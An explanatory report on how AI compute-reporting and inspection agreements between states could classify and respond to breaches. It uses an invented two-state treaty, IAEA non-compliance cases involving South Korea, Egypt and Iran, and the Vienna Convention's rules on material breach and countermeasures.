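# Enforcement and consequences of non-compliance in AI compute-reporting and inspection agreements

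## What these agreements require and which ones exist

An AI compute-reporting and inspection agreement requires states or companies to report the computing power they use for AI and to let inspectors check the reports. Researchers have drafted such agreements, and governments already impose some of their requirements on companies. But no binding international agreement of this kind was publicly known to be in force in early December 2026.

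Any agreement on AI compute reporting and inspection needs to settle what happens when a party breaks it. Breaches can range from filing a monthly report a week late to secretly training a forbidden model, with cases in between such as a site manager keeping inspectors waiting at the gate until evening. Whether a minor breach should ever put the whole agreement in doubt depends first on what the agreement requires of its parties.

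### Why compute is countable

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. The size of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Nearly all of this work happens on specialised chips, and the common unit for a stock of chips is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100.

The case for basing an agreement on chips is that large numbers of them are hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. They point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier development needs thousands of them, and that they come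 from a concentrated supply chain. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Research ideas can't be tracked in the same way, so the draft has to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to police them.

Some arithmetic shows why the large sites matter most. Suppose that one H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, which is roughly 40% of its peak and a fair guess for a well-run job. The length of a run is then its total FLOP divided by that rate times the number of chips:

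| H100s in use | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 5 years | about 500 years |
| 750 | about 39 days | about 11 years |
| 10,000 | about 3 days | about 290 days |
| 100,000 | about 7 hours | about 29 days |

Nobody waits 500 years for a model. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore means many thousands of chips, in one place or in closely linked places, with the buildings, cooling and electricity bills to match. (Newer chips are faster than the H100, so the real counts are lower, but the proportions hold.)

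### Declarations, thresholds and inspections

A declaration is a party's own report of its chips, data centres or training runs. A good declaration lets the other side compare the computation a site reported with the amount it could have performed. At the rate above, a site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 FLOP in a 30-day month. If the jobs on that month's report add up to only 7 × 10^24, the gap may be due to idle time, repairs or an unlisted job.

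That sum only works for sites the inspectors know about. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from a team mostly at the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of compute are what the party claims, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether on spare capacity in a known data centre or in a hidden one. Routine visits to declared sites do little to find hidden data centres. Challenge inspections, an idea borrowed from arms control, are meant to help by letting inspectors visit a site at short notice when another party suspects a breach. Scher and colleagues list them among the ways of finding chips, along with supply-chain records, intelligence work and monitoring power consumption.

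A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a reporting duty or a ban applies. It can count operations or hardware, and the draft by Scher and colleagues does both. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and requires neither below 10^22 FLOP. It also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

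The two thresholds work well together for forbidden runs, which would take sixteen H100s about five years, but less well for runs that need approval. The same chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so a small laboratory could carry out a run that needs approval on unmonitored hardware.

Thresholds also become outdated because algorithms improve, so a given number of FLOP yields a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues leave their thresholds open to revision partly for that reason. Baker and colleagues caution that proving a run stayed under a limit does not show that the limit was the right one.

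Baker and colleagues, whose paper has not been formally peer reviewed, describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use external devices such as network taps and power meters, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence). They expect that a determined state could evade the technical layers until much more research is done, but that the human layers could start with little preparation. Scher and colleagues likewise want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips at first, with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips added later. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely heavily on inspectors visiting data centres and asking questions, so refusing them entry would damage it more than it would damage an agreement with trusted sensors on every rack.

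Baker and colleagues briefly address refused inspections in a footnote. They suggest that a refusal to cooperate could itself count as a procedural violation and could also support a presumption that the party is hiding a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Much of the debate about enforcement concerns how far to take that presumption.

### Agreements with and without limits

Some agreements would require only reports and access for inspectors. A state could train whatever it liked, as long as it declared the run and let inspectors confirm the declaration. Such an agreement is meant to show each side how much compute the other has and roughly what it does with it, so that neither has to plan around rumours. Because it sets no limit on training, a state could break it only by failing to report properly or to give inspectors access.

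Other agreements would limit what the parties may build or train, and would use reports and access to check compliance. The Scher draft is a strict example. Its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is less compute than was used to train some models already in public use. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Baker and colleagues give an example of a milder limit, a rule requiring developers to test a frontier model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before deploying it widely.

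Verification is much the same whether an agreement requires only reports or also includes a ban, because inspectors have to establish which models, data and code ran on the chips either way. A missing report breaches both kinds of agreement, but under an agreement with a ban it may also be a sign that the ban has been broken, and the other party has to decide how seriously to take that possibility.

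### Where the duties arise today

Compute-reporting and inspection duties between states exist only in proposals. The Scher draft would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition, with an executive council to govern the agreement. Its enforcement provisions range from sanctions to the disruption of forbidden projects. The draft concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

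Governments can also require companies within their own borders to report, as the European Union and the United States do for some AI developers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company that breaches such a requirement answers to its regulator, and no treaty is involved.

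The most developed duties are conditions on chip exports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, began to consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Several of the conditions, set out in the Federal Register (2026), would suit an inspection treaty. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm what the chips can do. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must provide a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States. However, all the chip testing takes place before the chips leave the country, and the conditions do not give American inspectors a right to enter a Chinese data centre at five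 days' notice.

Under a second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies, or those of other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. A separate licence requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for recipients with American headquarters, provided the supplier files monthly reports.

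Under the November rule, a data centre that cannot or will not give enough information about its customers raises a "red flag". Unless the supplier resolves the flag before the sale, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises clients that a supplier cannot treat missing customer information as evidence that it needs no licence. This is the presumption from the Baker footnote, already applied in a commercial setting. It is easier to sustain there than between states, because the government that draws the inference also controls the chips and can withhold them without anyone's consent.

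### Where US–China talks stand after Shenzhen

The United States and China are the two governments whose participation matters most. In September 2026, they agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements side by side. The quoted passages match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a line of communication, but neither mentions declarations of compute or inspectors.

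The incident notification channel was not yet operational days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to VOA (2026), which drew on Reuters. The two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials. Basic terms were also unsettled. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. Accounts from after the meeting do not report that the channel has opened or that the dialogue round due in November took place.

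The Shenzhen talks produced an oral understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced this on television, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also spoke warmly of minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked what those would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech site iDNES.cz.

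Anything firmer looks unlikely in the near term. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The November chip rule took effect on the day he met Xi, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports both and quotes an economist who thinks that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has reduced the chance of safety talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". However, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules and would work on them together, and they were due to meet again in Miami in December.

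The incident channel would not be a compute-inspection agreement even if it started working. The voluntary accord that the White House concluded with leading AI companies in September 2026 is not one either. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal controls in place, and a committee of its board should have met to review compliance. The auditor is hired by the company rather than sent by a rival state, and none of these milestones concerns how much compute a company owns or uses.

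### The invented agreement between A and B

With no agreement in force to observe, an invented one has to serve as the worked example. Two states, A and B, sign a treaty with these terms:

- Each state declares 100 data centres.
- Each state sends the other a monthly report on every one of them.
- Each state admits a challenge inspection within five days of a request.
- Neither state may carry out a training run above 10^26 FLOP, or allow one on its territory.

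The treaty sets a limit, but it is a hundred times looser than the one in the Scher draft and would leave DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B legal. Each state files 1,200 reports a year, for a total of 2,400. The treaty does not yet have a clause on what happens after a breach.

A missing monthly report matters more at a larger site. On the figures in the table above, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in about 29 days, so one missing report could cover the entire run. At a site with 10,000 H100s, one missing report could cover about a tenth of such a run.

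## How minor, procedural and core breaches differ

Before A and B can add a clause on breaches to their treaty, they need a way to tell a serious breach from a trivial one. How serious a breach is and what kind of duty it violates are separate distinctions, and a rule that treats every reporting failure as minor and every violation of the training limit as grave would conflate them.

Whether a breach is procedural or substantive depends on which duty the party broke. A procedural breach is a failure to report, notify, give access or keep records. A substantive breach goes beyond a limit or ban on what a party may build, own or train. Whether a breach is minor or core depends on the damage to the agreement. A minor breach leaves the agreement's purpose and the ability to check it intact, while a core breach violates a term that the agreement exists to secure or cannot work without. All four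 combinations can occur:

| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A monthly report arrives ten days late | A miscalculated training run ends 5% over the limit |
| Core | A state hides a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents | A state secretly trains a model with ten times the permitted compute |

A breach's place in the table depends on the treaty. The A–B treaty puts no cap on chips, so the hidden cluster breaks only the duty to declare. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which limits unmonitored chips as well as training, the same cluster would also be a substantive breach. Under an agreement that requires only reports and access, every breach is procedural, so parties that treated all procedural breaches as minor could never call a breach serious.

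### Five incidents under the A–B treaty

Suppose that A commits each of the following breaches and B finds out. (The figures assume the same speed per chip as before.)

If A's monthly report on a site with 100,000 H100s is true but arrives ten days late, A has committed a minor procedural breach. B has ten fewer days to react, but the delay hardly changes what B can detect. A forbidden run at that site takes only about 29 days, so one that began on the first of the month could have ended before even a punctual report was due.

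A undercounts the chips at one site by 2%. If the site holds 10,000 H100s, the report leaves out 200, which alone would take about 40 years to reach the limit. At a site with 100,000, the missing 2,000 would take about four years. B slightly misjudges A's capacity, which a recount would correct, so this breach is also minor and procedural.

B requests a challenge inspection, its inspectors arrive on time, and A keeps them outside for three weeks. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, nearly three-quarters of the limit. Staff could also delete logs and move equipment, which is probably the greater worry, because the inspectors may then never learn what the site was doing when B became suspicious. The treaty gives B no other right to test a suspicion at short notice, so this procedural breach is also a core one.

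A has an undeclared cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run at the limit in about 145 days. B receives no monthly report on the cluster and cannot request an inspection of a site it doesn't know about. A is allowed to own the chips, so the breach is again one of procedure, but it counts as core because it puts a large training site out of reach of every check in the treaty.

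Finally, suppose A declares a training run that ended 5% over the limit. With 100,000 H100s, the excess amounts to about 35 hours of work. B might not be able to measure it from outside, because estimating compute from chips and running time also requires assuming how hard the chips worked. Changing that assumption from 40% of their peak speed to 42% raises the estimate by 5%. The breach is substantive because A exceeded the limit itself, but minor because a single honest overrun of this size does not defeat the limit's purpose.

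### Why no single criterion is enough

To judge how serious a breach is, it helps to ask what the other party lost, whether the offender can remedy the breach, whether it was deliberate, and whether it is one of a series.

| Incident | What B lost | Can A repair it? | A possible innocent cause | What a series would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report ten days late | Time | Yes, by sending the report | An understaffed office | Keep B's information permanently out of date |
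| Chips undercounted by 2% | A little information | Yes, by recounting | Chips away for repair | Hide a large stock of chips |
| Inspectors kept out for three weeks | Time and perhaps evidence | Only in part | A safety fault at the site | Make inspections worthless |
| 20,000 chips undeclared | Information about a whole site | For the future, but past use may stay unknown | A ministry that did not know of the site | Create a second, unmonitored fleet |
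| Run 5% over the limit | The limit, narrowly | No, though A can delete the model | A miscalculation | Raise the limit in practice |

Minor and core breaches can cause the same kind of loss. The late report and the locked gate both delayed B, and the undercount and the hidden cluster both deprived B of information, but only the locked gate and the hidden cluster are core breaches. Only the overrun violated the limit, so a rule that reserved the heaviest response for such violations would punish A more for 35 hours of extra training than for hiding a cluster that could do an entire forbidden run.

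Ranking the breaches by how easily they can be repaired gives an even odder result, since the hidden cluster looks like the lesser offence. A can put the cluster on its list tomorrow and let the inspectors in, but it can't undo the overrun, because its researchers keep what they learned even if it deletes the model.

B can rarely observe A's intent, which makes it hard to use as a test of severity, even though it seems a more natural one. Each of the five incidents has a plausible innocent cause. Even the locked gate might have one, since Carlson (2022) accepts in *IAEA safeguards*, which deals with nuclear inspections, that a major safety problem may justify closing a site to inspectors for a limited time. Knowing A's intent also wouldn't tell B how serious a breach is. A minister who holds back a report for ten days to show annoyance breaches the agreement deliberately but does almost no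 harm, while a ministry that honestly overlooked 20,000 chips has still left them in the hands of whoever runs the cluster.

A series of minor breaches can amount to a core breach. Suppose that A's 100 data centres hold 10,000 H100s each. If A undercounts by 2% at every one, its reports omit 20,000 chips, as many as the hidden cluster contains. If A has moved the missing chips to one place, the undercounts and the hidden cluster are the same breach. But the hidden cluster is a core breach the first time B finds it. The number of breaches is therefore a poor measure of severity. The two states file 2,400 reports a year, so if only 1% are late, there are 24 late reports a year, and a simple count would rank them as more serious than one secret data centre.

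A better measure is how much the breach could have hidden or allowed, compared with what a forbidden run needs. By this measure, 200 missing chips are negligible and 20,000 are serious. But B often learns the amount only after a long investigation, and it may never learn it if its inspectors are locked out for three weeks. Until it knows, B can use the other criteria as clues. Repeated small errors raise the chance that more is missing, and a party that conceals something presumably thinks it worth concealing.

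### False declarations and incomplete ones

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states do not divert material to weapons, assesses declarations for "correctness" and "completeness". A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state has to declare. A's 2% undercount makes its declaration incorrect, because the number given for a listed site is false. The hidden cluster makes the declaration incomplete, even if every number A reported is true.

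Baker and colleagues set inspectors two tasks: checking declared compute, which tests correctness, and looking for undeclared compute, which tests completeness. The second task gets harder as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Satellites should therefore detect a cluster of 20,000 in one building, unless A disguises it, but might miss four clusters of 5,000.

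Epoch AI, the research group whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, had located facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced many more chips to an owner, but the owners of hundreds of thousands to millions of chips remained unknown. Twenty thousand chips are about 0.1% of the world total.

A false entry can be a typing error, since "false" here means only untrue, so it is not necessarily worse than a missing one. A false entry that hides an omission is more worrying, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes such a case. South Korean scientists irradiated a small fuel assembly in a research reactor in 1981 and dissolved it in April and May 1982 to study how to separate plutonium. An inventory dated 31 May 1982 still placed the assembly in the reactor,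 and in 1983 South Korea reported it as discarded and never irradiated. Both entries were incorrect. The accounts were also incomplete, because they omitted the solution containing the plutonium, and the false entries gave inspectors a reason not to look for that solution.

### South Korea, Egypt and Iran

That experiment was one of several that South Korea disclosed in 2004. After the disclosures, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors had to decide how serious a reporting failure must be to count as non-compliance. Under the Agency's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it and must report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

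It is unclear how serious a breach must be to count as "non-compliance". The IAEA's glossary (2022) defines the term as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement, which gives inspectors their rights. A late report would fit that definition, but the glossary has no legal status. Carlson argues that the word implies a material breach, meaning one that legally permits suspension or termination, because the Security Council deals with threats to peace, not bookkeeping. Below that level, he distinguishes a "discrepancy", which the state can readily explain, from an "anomaly", which could point to diversion and may lead to a finding if it stays unresolved. A's 2% undercount would begin as a discrepancy and become an anomaly if nobody could find the chips.

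South Korea, Egypt and Iran had all failed to report nuclear material and work that they were required to report. IAEA documents describe the South Korean and Iranian cases. The figures for Egypt and Iran come from *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), written by a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department.

| | South Korea | Egypt | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported work or material | 200 mg of uranium enriched to as much as 77%; plutonium separation; about 154 kg of uranium metal | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride; 3 kg of uranium metal; fuel rods enriched to 10%; irradiation experiments | Centrifuge tests with 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride; experiments with about 800 kg of other uranium compounds and 30 kg of metal |
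| Director General's view | "Serious concern" | "Concern" | Breaches of the duty to comply, raising "serious concerns" |
| Board's response | Summary by the chair, November 2004 | Summary by the chair, 2005 | Finding of non-compliance, September 2005 |

Quantity alone doesn't explain the difference. South Korea produced about five times as much uranium metal as Iran used in its undeclared experiments, although Iran used far more of other uranium compounds.

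South Korea's strong point was that it reported the laser enrichment experiments itself. It told the IAEA about them in August 2004, while submitting its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. It said that the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. Its earlier record was worse. The IAEA had asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. The refusals may not have broken any duty, because the IAEA had requested the visits as a transparency measure before the Additional Protocol took effect. South Korea also maintained until August 2004 that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material. Inspectors had found traces of plutonium in 1997 and raised them in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the plutonium experiment until March 2004. The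 August disclosure also left out some uranium conversion, which the inspectors then found.

The IAEA Board made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea in the chair's conclusion of 26 November 2004 (IAEA, 2004). It shared the Director General's "serious concern", but noted that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. It also welcomed South Korea's corrections and cooperation.

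The Board treated Egypt similarly a few months later. Egypt attributed its failures to uncertainty about what it had to report, particularly for small quantities used in research. Its scientists had published some of the work, and some of it was decades old. However, Goldschmidt points out that the irradiation experiments took place between 1990 and 2003 and that Egypt had not declared the laboratories involved. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), an American research institute, adds that Egypt's atomic energy authority had told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the power to control all nuclear material in the country. The Director General left this out of his report to the Board. The authority's lack of power makes an honest mistake more believable, but it also means that the authority could not vouch that its own declaration was complete.

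The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution against Iran on 24 September 2005 by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, with South Korea voting in favour (IAEA, *Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2005). In the resolution, the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2005). It referred to a policy of concealment that had lasted until October 2003 and to important questions that remained open after two and a half years of inspections. It also acknowledged good progress in correcting the breaches and said it was "uncertain of Iran's motives". The Board therefore did not wait for proof of intent or treat the corrections as sufficient. It gave more weight to how long the breaches had lasted, the concealment and the remaining doubts about the programme.

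In November 2003, the Director General had already reported the failures named in the finding. Goldschmidt says the Board held back then mainly because Iran had promised to suspend uranium enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol. By September 2005, Iran had ended the full suspension and ignored the Board's call to restore it. The resolution describes the suspension as voluntary and not legally binding, yet Iran's handling of it seems to have helped determine when the Board attached a legal label to much older breaches.

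### Was the label applied consistently?

Goldschmidt thinks it was not. In his view all three states were in non-compliance, because a failure to declare nuclear material or activities must count as non-compliance if it lasts a long time or the state deliberately hides it. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the Director General's report to the Board uses the word "non-compliance", and he treats a breach of the "obligation to comply" as the same thing. He attributes the Board's restraint partly to politics. South Korea was taking part in talks over North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much more severe. He also thinks members probably did not want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran. Iran later exploited the inconsistency to argue that its referral to the Security Council had no legal basis.

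He does not claim that the cases were equally dangerous. In South Korea and Egypt he sees no sign of military involvement or a systematic policy of concealment. He also concedes that Egypt's failures would probably not have justified a special report to the Board individually, though their number and duration did.

On Carlson's reading, the Board can treat similar omissions differently if only one leaves a real possibility of diversion, which makes more sense of its decisions. The starting presumption is that a failure to declare may be part of a diversion, and the state has to show otherwise. The Board then considers what the material was, how it could contribute to a weapon and how well the state cooperated. Misunderstanding, poor training and weak regulators can all lead to material going undeclared, and Carlson finds these problems in both South Korea and Egypt. The states that negotiated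 the model safeguards agreement also wanted protection against findings over trivial matters.

That is a sensible test, but it is doubtful whether South Korea had passed it by November 2004. In its report to the Board, the IAEA described some of its assessments as preliminary. Inspectors could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made because the laboratories no longer existed. They were also still asking for the operating records of the plutonium experiment. In its report for 2007, the IAEA concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. This conclusion supported the Board's leniency but came after its decision. Goldschmidt complained that almost four years had passed without an updated report on Egypt.

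Goldschmidt wants the Board to separate the finding from the penalty. It would treat any special report on a single state as a report of non-compliance unless the report said otherwise, and then decide how to respond. Libya, which admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme, is a precedent. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance but praised its corrective steps and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and no new sanctions followed. Goldschmidt proposed the same treatment for South Korea and, with an updated report, for Egypt.

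He does leave room for judgement about smaller problems. He lists obstructing inspectors as a clear case of non-compliance, but counts delayed access among the problems that might justify a special report only if they accumulate. A three-week wait at A's gate could fit either description. At the IAEA, a Board with members who are not parties to the dispute would decide between them, but under the A–B treaty as it stands, B would decide despite also being the accuser.

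## What treaty law allows after a breach

Because the A–B treaty has no clause on breaches, the general law of treaties determines what B may do when A commits one. The central rule is Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980), which lets B end or suspend the treaty only after a material breach. B may respond to a lesser breach only with countermeasures, which are temporary and limited, or with unfriendly acts that break no obligation.

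The Convention does not bind every likely party to an AI agreement. China has joined it, but the United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it. The lack of ratification matters less for Article 60, because the International Court of Justice regards that article as in many respects a statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the Convention.

### What counts as a material breach

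A party commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty without a legal ground, as Party A would if it announced that it would file no more reports and admit no more inspectors. A party also commits a material breach if it violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty".

Under that wording, whether a breach is material depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation. The limit on training is plainly essential to the A–B treaty, so A's 5% overrun is a material breach on a literal reading. If monthly reporting is also essential, a report that arrives ten days late is a material breach on that reading too.

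The drafters don't seem to have wanted this result. Members of the International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, agreed unanimously that only a serious breach should give a right to end or suspend a treaty, according to the commentary in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). But they did not write seriousness into the definition of a "material" breach, so a state that wants to leave can rely on the wording while its opponent relies on the commentary. Ceylon complained in 1967 that it would often be difficult to determine whether a breach was "material", according to a compilation by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal organisation of Asian and African states.

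### Why the drafters preferred "material" to "fundamental"

The Commission was trying to satisfy two groups of lawyers. One group pointed out that no international police force exists, so the injured state needs to be able to threaten to end the treaty as a sanction. The other feared that a state would use a trivial or invented breach to escape a treaty it had come to find embarrassing. This fear had some basis, as the Commission noted that in many past cases the state denouncing a treaty had other reasons and alleged a violation mainly as a pretext.

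The International Law Commission rejected "fundamental" as the term for breaches that justify terminating or suspending a treaty. Readers might have taken the word to cover only breaches of provisions that directly touch the treaty's central purpose, but a party may also regard an ancillary provision as essential to making the treaty work, and might never have joined without it.

This reasoning applies well to inspection clauses. B accepted the limit on training because it expected to be able to check A's compliance, so the inspection clause is not ancillary, even though admitting inspectors does not itself prevent anyone from training a model. A therefore can't excuse locking inspectors out for three weeks by arguing that it never exceeded the limit. The reasoning does not help B if A files its reports in the wrong format, because B would presumably have signed the treaty whatever the format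 was.

Asking whether B would have signed without a provision helps identify the essential provisions, but not how serious A's violation of one must be. For example, A violates the same clause whether it opens a gate to inspectors an hour late or never opens it.

### Treaties with many parties

In a two-party treaty, a material breach by A lets B suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or terminate it. If other states join, Article 60 distributes those powers among them:

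| Who responds | Condition | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties together | They agree unanimously | Suspend or terminate the treaty, either with the offender alone or among everyone |
| One party | The breach affects it specially | Suspend the treaty between itself and the offender |
| Any party except the offender | The breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend the treaty with respect to itself |

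The Commission added the last rule with disarmament treaties in mind. Suppose a treaty has twenty parties and one of them, A, secretly trains a model that the treaty forbids. Another party, C, may want to resume training in response, but it can't do so against A alone, because its new model would also affect the other eighteen parties. Without a special rule, C would have to choose between violating its duties to them and obeying a limit that A ignores. The rule allows C to suspend its duties towards all the parties without asking permission.

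Parties to an agreement that requires only reports and access would probably need this rule less often. If the treaty has parties report to one another rather than to a common body, C could stop sending its reports to A and continue sending them to everyone else.

Under Article 60, the parties other than A can end a multilateral treaty only if they all agree, so one ally of A can block termination. This protects the treaty from a hasty majority, but states that want to expel A need either a different rule in the treaty text or a new treaty.

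### Suspending only part of the treaty

Under Article 44, a state must generally apply a ground for ending or suspending a treaty to the whole treaty. If the ground concerns only particular clauses, the state may end or suspend those clauses alone, provided that the rest of the treaty can operate without them, they were not an essential basis of the other side's consent, and continuing with the rest would not be unjust.

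Article 44 makes an exception for breach, which Article 60 governs. Article 60 allows suspension "in whole or in part", so B could stop admitting A's inspectors while keeping the training limit and monthly reports in force, without having to prove that the inspection clause is separable under Article 44. In practice, though, the clauses depend on one another. A training limit is much weaker without inspections, and B would have to consider whether it wanted A to rely on trust as well.

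During a suspension, Article 72 requires both parties to refrain from acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. Dismantling the inspection office or destroying past declarations would probably violate that duty. Training a model above the limit is a less clear case, because B could comply again afterwards but would still have the model.

### Notice and the danger of waiting

Even a clear material breach does not end a treaty automatically. Under Article 65, B must notify A in writing of the measure it proposes and the reasons for it. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If A does not object, B may go ahead. If A objects, the two must look for a solution by peaceful means, such as negotiation or arbitration. If they have not found one after twelve months, either may start a conciliation procedure through the UN Secretary-General, but the conciliators'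 report does not bind them.

A site with 100,000 H100s could complete three forbidden training runs in succession during B's three-month wait. B would presumably invoke special urgency, but the Convention does not define it, so the two states could spend the first weeks arguing over whether B had to wait at all. States outside the Convention may not be bound by the exact three-month period. The International Court of Justice has said only that these procedural articles generally reflect customary law and rest on a duty to act in good faith.

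B also takes a risk if it waits. Under Article 45, a state that knows about a breach and then accepts, expressly or by its conduct, that the treaty remains in operation can lose the right to invoke that breach. If B tolerated the locked gate for a year, kept exchanging reports and then cited the incident as a ground for termination, A could reply that B had acquiesced. B can reduce the risk by promptly protesting and reserving its rights.

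### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The United States took that approach in the 1980s. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences. It required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of each country and face outward, because a large radar deep inside the country might help direct a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites detected such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

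The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with its radar at Krasnoyarsk, but did not end the treaty. In August 1988 American officials called the radar a significant violation and warned that they would have to consider declaring a material breach. They reserved their legal rights and said that no new treaty on strategic arms was possible while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. The treaty remained in force until 2002, when the United States withdrew under the exit clause for other reasons.

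The United States could probably have made a good case for material breach. The rule on where radars could be placed was secondary to the limits on missile defences, but it existed to stop either side from preparing a larger defence in secret. Article 60 "entitles" the injured state to respond but does not oblige it to. The United States used the possibility of declaring a material breach as pressure for about as long as the radar was useful to its argument, while keeping to the treaty's other limits. It is less clear that this pressure got the radar removed, because Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet foreign policy generally, and an earlier Soviet leadership might have kept building.

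### Countermeasures

If A's breach is not material, or B wants to keep the treaty, B can turn to countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as refusing entry to A's inspectors, but that the law excuses because A broke its obligations first. The rules appear in the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, whose chapter on *Countermeasures* sets these main limits:

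- **Purpose.** B may act only to make A stop the breach and repair the damage. It may not act to punish A.
- **Proportionality.** The response must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake.
- **Reversibility.** B should, as far as possible, choose a measure that lets it resume its own duties afterwards.
- **Notice.** B must first call on A to comply, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent measures to preserve its rights before making that announcement.

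The Articles are not a treaty, but the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has treated their rule on proportionality as a recognised principle of customary law, according to the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*. Countermeasures may never involve the threat or use of force, or breach the inviolability of embassies and diplomats. The law of countermeasures therefore could not justify a military strike on a data centre, if that is what the draft by Scher and colleagues means by "disruption of forbidden projects".

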